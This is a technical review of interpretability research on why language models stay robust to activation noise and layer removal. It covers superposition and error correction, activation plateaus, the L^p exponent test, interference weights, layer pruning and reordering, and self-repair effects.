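Part of the gap between 7 and 90% of 4,096 comes from how the studies counted directions. Golden used stable rank, Fernando and Guitchounts squared the singular values, and Wang and colleagues did not. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) draws a similar distinction for activations inside feedforward layers, between a measure that follows the largest peaks and an entropy-based one that responds to the tail.

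Removing a direction is also a much larger change than disturbing it slightly. Suppose the later layers multiply changes along their most amplified direction by 1 and changes along another direction by 0.01. Noise of length 1 along the second direction changes the output by 0.01 units. If the activation normally has length 50 along that direction, it contributes 0.5 units to the output, and the projection in tailcalled's experiment would remove all of it. The model can therefore be barely affected by noise along a direction and still need that direction to compute its answer.

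Even with all these differences removed, the number of directions a network's output is sensitive to can differ from the number its inner layers use. A network that outputs a single number has an input–output Jacobian of rank at most 1, however many dimensions its inner layers use. A language model also stores information at one token for use at later tokens. The experiment on Llama by tailcalled had to preserve that information, while the chained Jacobians of isolated tokens left it out.

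For very small noise at one token, the relevant count of directions comes from that token's Jacobian and may be small. Many robustness experiments use noise about as long as the activation, and the Jacobian at the clean input can't describe the effect of noise that large. The count of roughly 2,000 can't either, because it measures the effect of deleting directions, not of adding noise to them.

In feedforward layers, the directions that matter seem to change from token to token rather than lie in one small subspace fixed for the whole layer. If the subspace were fixed, engineers could cut away most of the layer's matrices. If it changes, most random noise could still miss the directions that matter at each token, but almost any large cut would remove directions that some other token needs.

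## The view that models suppress noise to protect their features

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a model represents by a direction. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, but only a few are active at a time. This would explain why a language model can use few directions at any one token but nearly all of them over varied text. Having more features than dimensions makes the features interfere with each other, and some researchers think that models have learned to remove this interference. The same mechanism would then remove random noise that an experimenter adds.

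This view and the few-directions view predict different responses as noise increases. If later layers just ignore most directions, noise has a small effect, but the activations shift in proportion to it from the start. If later layers remove small errors, the output should stay almost unchanged up to some noise level and then change quickly.

### How features leak into each other

In the standard picture, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an activation is a sum of feature directions:

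x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_m w_m.

Here w_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. A space with d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions, so if m is larger than d, some feature directions must overlap. A layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of x with w_i. The result is f_i plus a small contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with w_i. These contributions are called interference.

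In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If 16 features are active with strength 1, their overlap with an inactive feature typically makes its reading about √16/64 ≈ 0.06 instead of 0. Isotropic noise of length r adds an error of about r/64. The activation has a length of about √16 = 4, so noise of the same length adds an error about as large as the error from overlap. This holds for any number of active features, because both errors are about the activation's length divided by √d, where d is the number of dimensions.

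A nonlinear step can remove errors of this size. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension, and no linear readout can recover more than half of each feature's variance. But if one feature pushes the value along it up, the other pushes it down, and the two are rarely active together, a ReLU recovers the first feature almost perfectly by keeping only the positive part.

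The table extends the 4,096-dimensional example. It assumes that a network treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 1/3, that 20,000 features are inactive, and that the errors are normally distributed.

| Noise length, relative to the activation | Typical error in a reading | Inactive features wrongly switched on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.088 | 1.6 |
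| 2 | 0.140 | about 170 |

The typical error grows smoothly, but the number of false features stays near zero and then rises steeply.

### Why computing on features requires correction

Storing overlapping features is easier than computing with them, because errors grow when one layer's output is the next layer's input. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) analysed this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Their basic operation is a logical AND of two features, which a single neuron can compute as ReLU(a + b − 1). If a is present and b is absent, the neuron correctly gives ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. If leakage adds 0.2 to both a and b, it gives ReLU(1.2 + 0.2 − 1) = 0.4, so the error has doubled. Another such step could raise it to 0.8, and the error can grow exponentially with depth.

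Hänni and colleagues therefore designed a feedforward layer that only cleans up. Let s be the largest number of features active at once. The layer works as follows:

1. It reads every feature with a dot product.
2. It connects each feature to about √(d/s) randomly chosen neurons, with a random sign for each connection. A feature that is present adds +1 or −1 to each of its neurons.
3. It rounds each neuron's value to a whole number between −2 and 2. Any value within 1/3 of such a number becomes exactly that number.
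4. It rescales the result, which is a fresh encoding of the same features.

If the incoming error is small enough, the error in the fresh encoding depends on the new directions and not on the incoming error. Alternating these layers with layers that compute ANDs lets a deep network of width d imitate a logical circuit with up to about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 262,000 features for d = 4,096. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) restates the guarantee and its conditions, which limit the number of active features and the amount of incoming interference.

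The theorem describes very wide networks and gives little information about any specific width. In the example with 16 active features and 20,000 in total, each neuron would collect the reading errors of about 78 features. If the signs are random, these errors add up to roughly 0.55, which is too much for the rounding step to remove. A real model of this width would need a more efficient method or fewer features.

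Hänni and colleagues also assumed that features are either on or off, and their network has no residual stream. In a transformer, the noisy vector stays in the stream, so a layer can remove an error only by adding a vector that points the opposite way. They acknowledge that many real features may not be sparse, and that their whole view of the computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

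There is little evidence that trained networks compute in superposition, even for toy models. One small network appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) found that its advantage came from a design that unintentionally mixed other inputs into the training targets. Without that mixing, the network did no better than a simple baseline that computes 50 of the functions. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) adds that several mechanisms are consistent with a layer having many more features than dimensions, so comparing the two numbers cannot show that a network computes in superposition.

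Like the few-directions view, the theory doesn't explain why a model still works when a layer is removed, because a correction mechanism wouldn't be expected to restore features that the layer never wrote.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested whether a real model shows the predicted flat region. They ran GPT-2 small on 10-token pieces of web text and perturbed the residual stream at the last token, just before the second layer, by rotating the vector towards a random direction without changing its length. They then measured the KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions.

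One experiment compared perturbations of real activations with perturbations of synthetic vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Around real activations, the KL divergence barely changed until the perturbation had turned the vector by about 40 degrees, a flat region called an activation plateau. Around synthetic vectors, it rose immediately. Random noise turns a vector by 40 degrees when the noise is about 84% as long as the vector.

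A simple form of the few-directions view can't easily explain this difference. The perturbations were random in both cases, so they should fall outside a fixed set of important directions equally often whatever the starting point. Heimersheim and Mendel used covariance-matched noise because isotropic noise had much less effect and would have made the model look more robust. The weaker effect of isotropic noise does fit the view, since isotropic noise puts more of its length into directions along which real activations hardly vary.

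Their explanation follows the theory and assumes that a real activation has around 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. A random perturbation changes many features slightly, but none enough to cross the threshold at which the model responds. A perturbation towards another real activation concentrates the change in fewer features, so it should cross the threshold sooner. They also observed this, although Lee and Heimersheim later found that the choice of baseline may account for much of that result.

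### Stable regions between real activations

The plateaus around different activations seem to join into larger regions. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the last token's vector after the first layer with A + α(B − A), where A and B come from two prompts and α increases gradually from 0 to 1. They measured how far the vector after the last layer moved from its original value.

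One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". Qwen2-0.5B predicts "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. The output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle and then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues interpret the jump as a boundary between two stable regions and the straight line as movement inside one. They divided each curve by its final value, so the straight lines show the shape of the change but not its size.

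They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Before training, the curves were nearly straight, so normalisation and the other fixed parts of the architecture do not create the regions without training. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and did not explain the exception.

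The regions are also much larger than the pieces that a network's on/off gates divide its inputs into. Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in Qwen2-0.5B's last layer changed sign, but the output appeared to cross only one boundary. This suggests that many neurons act together to form a region's edge. Janiak and colleagues call their evidence on the regions' size indirect.

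In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied how individual blocks of layers affect such regions, which they call basins. (Other researchers use that word for regions of weight settings.) They took a circle of vectors, all of the same length, that includes a real activation, and passed every point on it through one or more layers of Llama, OLMo or Qwen models. The layers are compressing differences where neighbouring points come out closer together than they do elsewhere on the circle.

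Finlayson and colleagues found a barrier between two real activations, meaning a stretch of the circle along which the layers spread points apart, but generally found none between two synthetic ones. Barrier height separated real pairs from synthetic pairs with a score of 0.94 to above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the amount of compression at a single activation did not distinguish real from synthetic vectors. This partly conflicts with the GPT-2 result, in which synthetic activations had no plateau, though they studied larger models and mostly followed the vectors through only a few layers.

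Changes in vector length gave more direct evidence of correction. Real activations usually grow as they pass through a layer, but many synthetic ones shrank, even those with the same mean and covariance as real ones. A layer only adds to the stream, so a vector can shrink only if the layer's output points partly against it. This rarely happens by chance in thousands of dimensions, but a correcting layer would have to produce such an output. Over several layers the synthetic vectors returned to normal growth, which Finlayson and colleagues interpreted as movement back towards the region of real activations. The test doesn't show that a perturbed activation returns to its own starting point, which robustness to noise would require.

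Like earlier researchers, they attribute the correction mainly to feedforward layers. They also used the regions to control a model. Adding a vector that points from the average English activation to the average Chinese one makes Llama 3.1 8B continue English text in Chinese. They compared the best fixed strength for this vector with a strength chosen for each token to place the activation at the most compressed point of the neighbouring region. On web text, 8.2% of next tokens were clearly not Chinese with the fixed strength, compared with 6.6% when the strength was chosen for each token. The best possible choice of strength would have given 3.9%. The gain is modest, but it shows that the regions predict the model's behaviour as well as describing its geometry.

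### Directions that break through early

If models suppress noise to protect their features, a push along a feature's direction should leave the plateau sooner than a push in a random direction. A preliminary experiment from March 2026 tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. To find directions that the models probably use, the researchers took 30 matched pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and in Mandarin. The difference between the two average activations is called a contrastive direction.

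They took 10 new English prompts and rotated the last token's activation vector towards the Mandarin direction, keeping its length fixed. They did this at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and at layer 7 in Qwen, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. For comparison, they rotated towards the difference between the activations of two random web texts. They also used directions from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers often treat those directions as a model's features.

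In all three models, the Mandarin direction left the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions, while the sparse-autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones. Directions from male to female and from Python to Haskell code showed the same pattern as the Mandarin direction in Gemma. In Qwen, the text began to change at about the same angle as the internal response, and at roughly 20 degrees about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin. The result held when the researchers let the vector's length change, when they measured KL divergence, and when they perturbed Gemma at layer 8, where the plateau was weaker.

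A model that is more sensitive to perturbations in some directions than in others is not necessarily correcting errors, because a matrix with unequal singular values has the same property without any threshold. A test that distinguishes the two must show that the model responds to individual features in a way that no matrix can reproduce.

### The L^p test

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim devised such a test by comparing a push along one candidate feature with a push that is split between two. Suppose a perturbation v changes later layers by an amount

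R(v) = F( Σ w_i |f_i · v|^p ),

where f_i is the direction of feature i, w_i is the model's sensitivity to it, and F turns the sum into a response. The exponent p sets how much a concentrated push matters compared with a spread-out one. A larger p makes the response depend more on the largest component.

With p = 2, the sum is a quadratic form vᵀAv, where A = Σ w_i f_i f_iᵀ is a d × d matrix. However many features go into the sum, A has at most d perpendicular eigenvectors. If the response is equally sensitive to all of them, it is the same in every direction. Otherwise, some mixtures of the most sensitive features get a stronger response than the least sensitive features. A model with more features than dimensions therefore cannot respond more strongly to every feature than to the mixtures between them. A network that responds linearly, according to its Jacobian J, also gives p = 2, because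 the squared change in its output is vᵀJᵀJv.

A higher exponent p can make a push along a feature have more effect than a random push of the same length. For example, 8,192 equally important features in 4,096 dimensions can be arranged as two complete sets of perpendicular directions, where each direction in one set overlaps each direction in the other by 1/64. With p = 2, a push of length 1 along a feature has an effect of 1 + 4,096 × (1/64)² = 2. A push of length 1 in any other direction has the same effect, because its squared overlaps with each set add up to 1. With p = 3, a push along a feature has an effect of 1 + 4,096 × (1/64)³, or about 1.02, while a typical random push has an effect of about 0.05. The random push would have to be about 2.7 times as long to match the effect of the push along a feature, compared with about 1.35 times as long with p = 2.3.

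To estimate p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated real activations towards mixtures of two directions and recorded the angle at which the response crossed a threshold. Let α_1 and α_2 be the crossing angles for the two pure directions, and let φ set the mixture, from all of the first direction at 0 to all of the second at 90 degrees. The model above then predicts that the crossing angle α satisfies

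(sin α cos φ / sin α_1)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α_2)^p = 1.

For p = 2 this curve is an ellipse, and for larger p it bulges outwards towards a rectangle. If both pure directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture crosses the threshold when sin α is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for a pure direction. That factor is 1 for p = 2, about 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as p grows. The test therefore has to detect a small difference. If both pure directions crossed the threshold at 30 degrees, an even mixture with p = 2.3 would cross it at about 31.5 degrees.

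Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used 30 short web texts and took the median response at each angle. In Gemma 2 9B, they fitted an exponent of 2.40 to a pair of directions for wealth and gender, and the fitted curve missed the measured points by 1.2% on average. They then repeated the fit for six kinds of direction. They built 33 contrastive directions, covering 14 concepts, 10 languages and 9 programming languages, and kept only pairs that were nearly perpendicular. Other directions came from MELBO, a method that searches for the directions that change later layers most, without labelled prompts. The controls were the directions along which activations vary most (principal components), random directions, and averages of 30 differences between unrelated activations.

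| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences of unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The most demanding control is built from pairs of unrelated activations. It uses the same averaging procedure as the contrastive directions and has the covariance of real activations, but its pairs share no concept. Its exponent was close to 2. The contrastive and sparse-autoencoder exponents were clearly above those of the controls. The interval for MELBO overlapped the controls' intervals, so its result is weaker evidence.

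When the researchers gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. They also tested contrastive directions in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B, and varied the layers, thresholds, texts and measures of response. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. They ran the sparse-autoencoder test only on Gemma.

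They tested the method on a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network removes Gaussian noise from inputs with two active features, and it has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Its weights are random, and the researchers tuned only the scale of its input and output. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions, between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them, and 2 along random directions. An exponent of 2.3 in a language model could therefore come from larger true exponents, measured along directions that only approximate the features. The toy network differs from a language model in many ways, including an unusual activation function, so it is better evidence for the method than for any particular exponent.

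The researchers had hoped to find features by searching for directions with the largest exponents, but preliminary searches returned directions that had high exponents and did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that an exponent above 2 seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

### Why the two sparse-autoencoder results agree

Sparse-autoencoder directions looked like random ones in the March experiment but more like features in the L^p test, because the two experiments measured different things. The March experiment compared the angles at which directions leave the plateau. The L^p test normalizes by each direction's crossing angle, so it measures only whether a pure direction works better than a mixture. Two directions that both leave the plateau as late as random ones can still have p = 2.3 if their mixture leaves it even later.

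The choice of directions also differed. The March experiment used the autoencoder features most active on each prompt, and features picked at random or for their activity on prompts in the other class gave similar results. The L^p test used the 33 features most active over 10,000 texts, and perturbed the same 30 activations each time. Features that are active on so many texts may match the model's own directions better than typical autoencoder features do.

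The results suggest that the model responds somewhat differently to these directions but is not very sensitive to them. These results don't show that the autoencoders have found the model's features. A contrastive direction such as English to Mandarin may combine many features that all push the output the same way, which would explain why even small perturbations along it change the output.

### Interference that a model tolerates

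A model can also carry interference without removing it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic measured this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and computed the strength of every direct connection between its tokens, positions, features and output scores. These strengths, called virtual weights, come from multiplying the matrices that write to the stream by the matrices that read from it. The model has about 331 million virtual weights but only 2.9 million trained weights, so the virtual weights can't all be set independently, and some must be by-products of others.

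In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the strongest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. It persists because other connections lower the score of "utions" so far that this one hardly affects the probabilities.

Turner and colleagues measured a weight's effectiveness by estimating the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. They measured its helpfulness as the average rise in loss when they removed it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

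Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights across the whole model raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In a random sample, though, about 48% of weights were helpful on average. The useful part of this model is therefore larger than the few-directions view suggests, although much of it contributes very little.

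In a one-layer network, no later layer can correct errors in the final scores. The model works despite interference because stronger, correct connections outweigh it. Training does little to remove a bad connection that rarely affects the output. Random noise in a weight matrix might be harmless for the same reason, since it adds many small errors like those the model already has. A model can therefore be robust because it tolerates noise, and the presence of interference does not prove that the model also corrects it.

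### Plateaus without superposition

LawrenceC, a commenter on the GPT-2 experiment, argued that its results would follow even without superposition. A good model should give nearly the same answer to nearly the same input. For instance, a multiple-choice question has the same answer whichever worked examples precede it, though the activations differ slightly. Training would therefore make the output stable around activations that occur in practice, but not around synthetic ones. LawrenceC attributed the weak effect of random perturbations to geometry, since they mostly miss the directions a model reads.

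Heimersheim agreed that the experiment could not show whether superposition exists. He replied that the argument explains why a model should be stable but not what makes it stable. The KL divergence should detect changes that large gaps between the scores of the top answers could otherwise hide. The final conversion to probabilities is also unlikely to explain the stability, because the difference between random pushes and pushes towards real activations disappeared when he perturbed the last layer instead of the second. This left explanations in which later layers shrink an early error, perhaps just because ReLU neurons respond only above a threshold. He still considers this a form of error correction, though it need not be the kind that Hänni and colleagues described. They too call the GPT-2 plateaus weak evidence for their mechanism.

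Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge similar doubts about the L^p test, since plateaus might reflect a robustness that models learn for some other reason. They answer that the exponents still separate candidate features from controls, whatever causes the plateaus. This is fair, but it supports a narrower claim than computation in superposition, because a network with fewer features than dimensions would also give an exponent above 2 if it had a separate threshold for each feature. The test is therefore good evidence that models respond to some directions in a thresholded way, but weaker evidence that they need to because their features overlap.

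Their other alternative is that real activations lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the stream, and that later layers push small deviations back onto it, with no fixed list of feature directions involved. This would explain the plateaus around real activations and the shrinking of synthetic ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider it broadly consistent with their own results.

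## The view that other layers make up for a damaged one

Models usually keep working after losing a single middle layer, which noise suppression cannot explain. One explanation is that the other layers make up for the missing one. They may do so passively, by contributing what they always did, or actively, by changing their output after the damage, which researchers call self-repair.

### Many contributions to one sum

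Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the vector after L layers is a sum:

x_L = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + … + f_L(x_{L−1}),

where f_ℓ stands for everything that layer ℓ computes. Deleting a layer removes one term. If 32 layers wrote perpendicular vectors of equal length, losing one of them would turn their sum by only about 10 degrees.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) write the residual stream as the sum of the input embedding and each layer's output. They explain that this sum alone doesn't show that a layer can be removed safely, because each layer's output depends on what earlier layers wrote to the stream. Without layer ℓ, the next layer receives x_{ℓ−1} instead of x_ℓ, and the mismatch is small only if layer ℓ barely changed the stream. The mismatch also carries over into every later layer, so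 deleting an early layer should do more harm than deleting a late one.

### Running the middle layers in the wrong order

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, measured this dependence by changing how a trained model runs its middle layers. They worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, and did not retrain Llama after the changes. They scored Llama on five benchmarks, with scores scaled so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model's performance. The table lists the Llama variants from least to most harmful.

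| Variant | What the middle layers did |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All read the same input, and the model averaged the results and fed the average back in, three times |
| Random order | Ran one after another in shuffled order |
| Reverse order | Ran from last to first |
| Parallel | All read the same input once, and the model averaged the results |
| Skipped | Did not run |
| Repeated | The centre layer ran in place of each of them |

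Scores fell gradually as the changes affected more layers, except in the repeated-layer variant, where they soon dropped to chance. Running layers in the wrong order hurt scores less than skipping them, so a middle layer can work with a residual stream unlike those it received in training. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share one way of representing information but process it differently.

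Repeating a single layer is a harsh test of whether neighbouring layers do similar work, because layers that partly overlap could still fail it. A layer run ten times in a row may add nearly the same vector each time, moving the residual stream far from anything the later layers can use.

If M layers each read x, the average of their outputs is x + (1/M) Σ f_i(x), so the parallel variant also shrinks each layer's contribution to 1/M of its size. This may be why looping helped, and why the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to M.

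Running layers in parallel lowered scores gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Multi-step tasks seem to need one layer's result as another's input. Nepal and colleagues found that certain layers are essential for maths, which is consistent with this.

### Deleting up to half the layers

Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They measured the angle between the residual stream entering each block and the one leaving it, at the last token of each text, and deleted the block with the smallest angle. They then "healed" the model by training small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

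On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, accuracy stayed flat as more layers were removed, then dropped sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. After healing, removing the deepest layers except the last worked nearly as well as choosing blocks by angle.

An intact model can compensate less than these figures suggest, because healing lets the remaining layers learn to do without the missing ones. Unhealed models kept their question-answering scores only when fewer layers were removed, and healing made a large difference to their next-token predictions. Even in healed models, the loss on web text rose smoothly as more layers were removed. Scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sentence's ending, fell after any amount of pruning. A model's multiple-choice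 score can therefore stay flat even though damage builds up from the first deleted layer.

### Small contributions that a model needs

The pruning method assumes that a model can do without a layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) tested this assumption by removing layers one at a time and measuring the loss in accuracy. In OLMo, layer 16 barely changed the stream's direction, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy fell to chance.

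Across 28 middle layers in each of three models, the correlation between the two measures was moderate in Pythia (0.46 in absolute value), weak in Mistral (0.23) and very weak in OLMo (0.15). Ranking the layers by how far they turned the residual stream gave the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Exact ranks are hard to match, but random ranking would have been wrong only slightly more often, in 96.4% of cases.

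Hinostroza and colleagues also proved that, for any dataset of distinct texts, there is a transformer that answers perfectly but gets everything wrong without the layer that rotates the residual stream least, however small that rotation is. Their construction needs later layers that amplify the small change, and other layers that make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the prediction. The theorem shows only that such a transformer exists, but OLMo's layer 16 suggests that training can produce something similar.

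Whether a layer is redundant also depends on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on a maths dataset and about 1% on a coding one, and removing Mistral's layer 23 improved its maths accuracy by about 25%. The team then repeated the pruning test on Llama 3 8B, choosing layers by how much accuracy fell on training questions when each was removed. The model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed. Part of the harm that Gromov and colleagues saw therefore came from removing the wrong layers.

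### Self-repair after a removal

To measure self-repair, researchers first compute a component's direct effect, the amount its output adds to a token's score through the final output matrix. If nothing else changed, removing the component would lower the score by that amount. If a component has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this compensation in a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts. In one example, disabling the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. The late feedforward layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less after the damage.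 When the damage was in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Training with dropout could teach a model to cope with missing parts, but this model's developers did not use it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which gives an advantage to networks that can cope. Their measure works poorly for early layers, which have almost no direct effect, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to the layers whose loss does the most damage.

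Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. In Pythia-1B, they replaced each head's output over a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers of this and other models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average. It also varied greatly from token to token, from almost no recovery to predictions that were better without the head.

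### Repair that comes from rescaling

Some of this repair involves no change in any later layer. Before the final output matrix, the model divides the stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct token's score as

change = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

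If the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling alone offsets 0.29 of the 0.5, so a 2% change in length can look like substantial compensation.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide. Later estimates are lower, but they are shares of the repair, while the 30% is a share of the effect removed, so the figures are not directly comparable. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed ten GPT-2 XL heads that find a name earlier in the prompt. The model recovered 0.97 units of the score difference between the right name and the wrong one, of which rescaling supplied about 0.14. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the response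 they checked to rescaling.

### Opposition that exists before the damage

A later component can also appear to compensate for a removed one without taking over its function. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. They found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. For one head in the original Llama 7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the final feedforward layer made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

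Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair works this way. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied their signal λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line:

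contribution = own_r + γ_r λ.

Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions well at values in between. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ_r reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A negative slope means that the component already counteracts the neurons in the undamaged model and stops doing so when their signal is removed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks more like a reserve. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads copy a name to the output. Removing them lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

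The straight-line rule can produce the same pattern. Suppose the main component adds λ to the score and the backup adds 0.7 − 0.7λ. In the intact model λ is 1, so the backup adds nothing and removing it alone doesn't change the score. Removing the main component lowers the score by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 1. The backup seems to become active after the damage, although its rule never changes. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test on this task in GPT-2 small followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

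Gupta and colleagues tested whether compensation depends on a model's size. They removed enough name-finding heads from Pythia models to take away 0.5 units of direct effect. The model with 410 million weights recovered all of it, while the one with 12 billion still lost about 0.38. Before the damage, the smaller model's other heads lowered the right name's score more, so the model could recover more when that effect weakened. This kind of repair is therefore unlikely to be the main reason large models tolerate damage, though the evidence comes from one narrow skill.

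They also tried a disturbance closer to weight noise. In the 410-million-weight model, they rounded the weights of ten such heads to 4 bits, with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 units, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Opposition is also common between neighbouring layers of undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the two vectors often pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never reach −0.1. In OLMo, the pattern developed during training. GPT-2 and Phi do not have it, so it can't explain the self-repair in GPT-2.

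To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, the team multiplied one layer's output by factors from 0 to 2. When they doubled the output, the next layer wrote more strongly in the opposite direction. When they removed it, the next layer added a vector partly in the missing direction, most clearly in early layers. This is compensation in the same sense as above, since a layer that subtracts less when the previous layer writes less makes up part of the loss. The team warns that removing a layer's output puts the model in states that never occur in ordinary use.

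### Damage that starts in the input

Typing errors disturb the stream from the first layer on, so no layer receives clean input. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions with typing errors, scanning errors and words swapped for homophones. They measured how far each layer's activations moved from their values on the clean text. Separately, they restored the clean activations at one layer and counted how many wrong answers became correct.

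In Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, restoring a layer tended to help less the more that layer had moved, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Restoration helped most in roughly the first eight layers. Neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on only about three to five independent observations. More layers can also benefit from an early restoration, which may account for some of the pattern. The team excluded the other three models from this comparison because restoring every layer recovered too few of their answers.

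In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, the later layers shrank the disturbance by roughly a fifth to three fifths, while in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 it mostly grew with depth. The shrinkage did not preserve correct answers, though it resembles repair. With three further kinds of typing error, the disturbance at the last layer was about five times as large in Llama 3 as in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama 3 kept 87–90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, compared with 60–72% for Phi-3.5.

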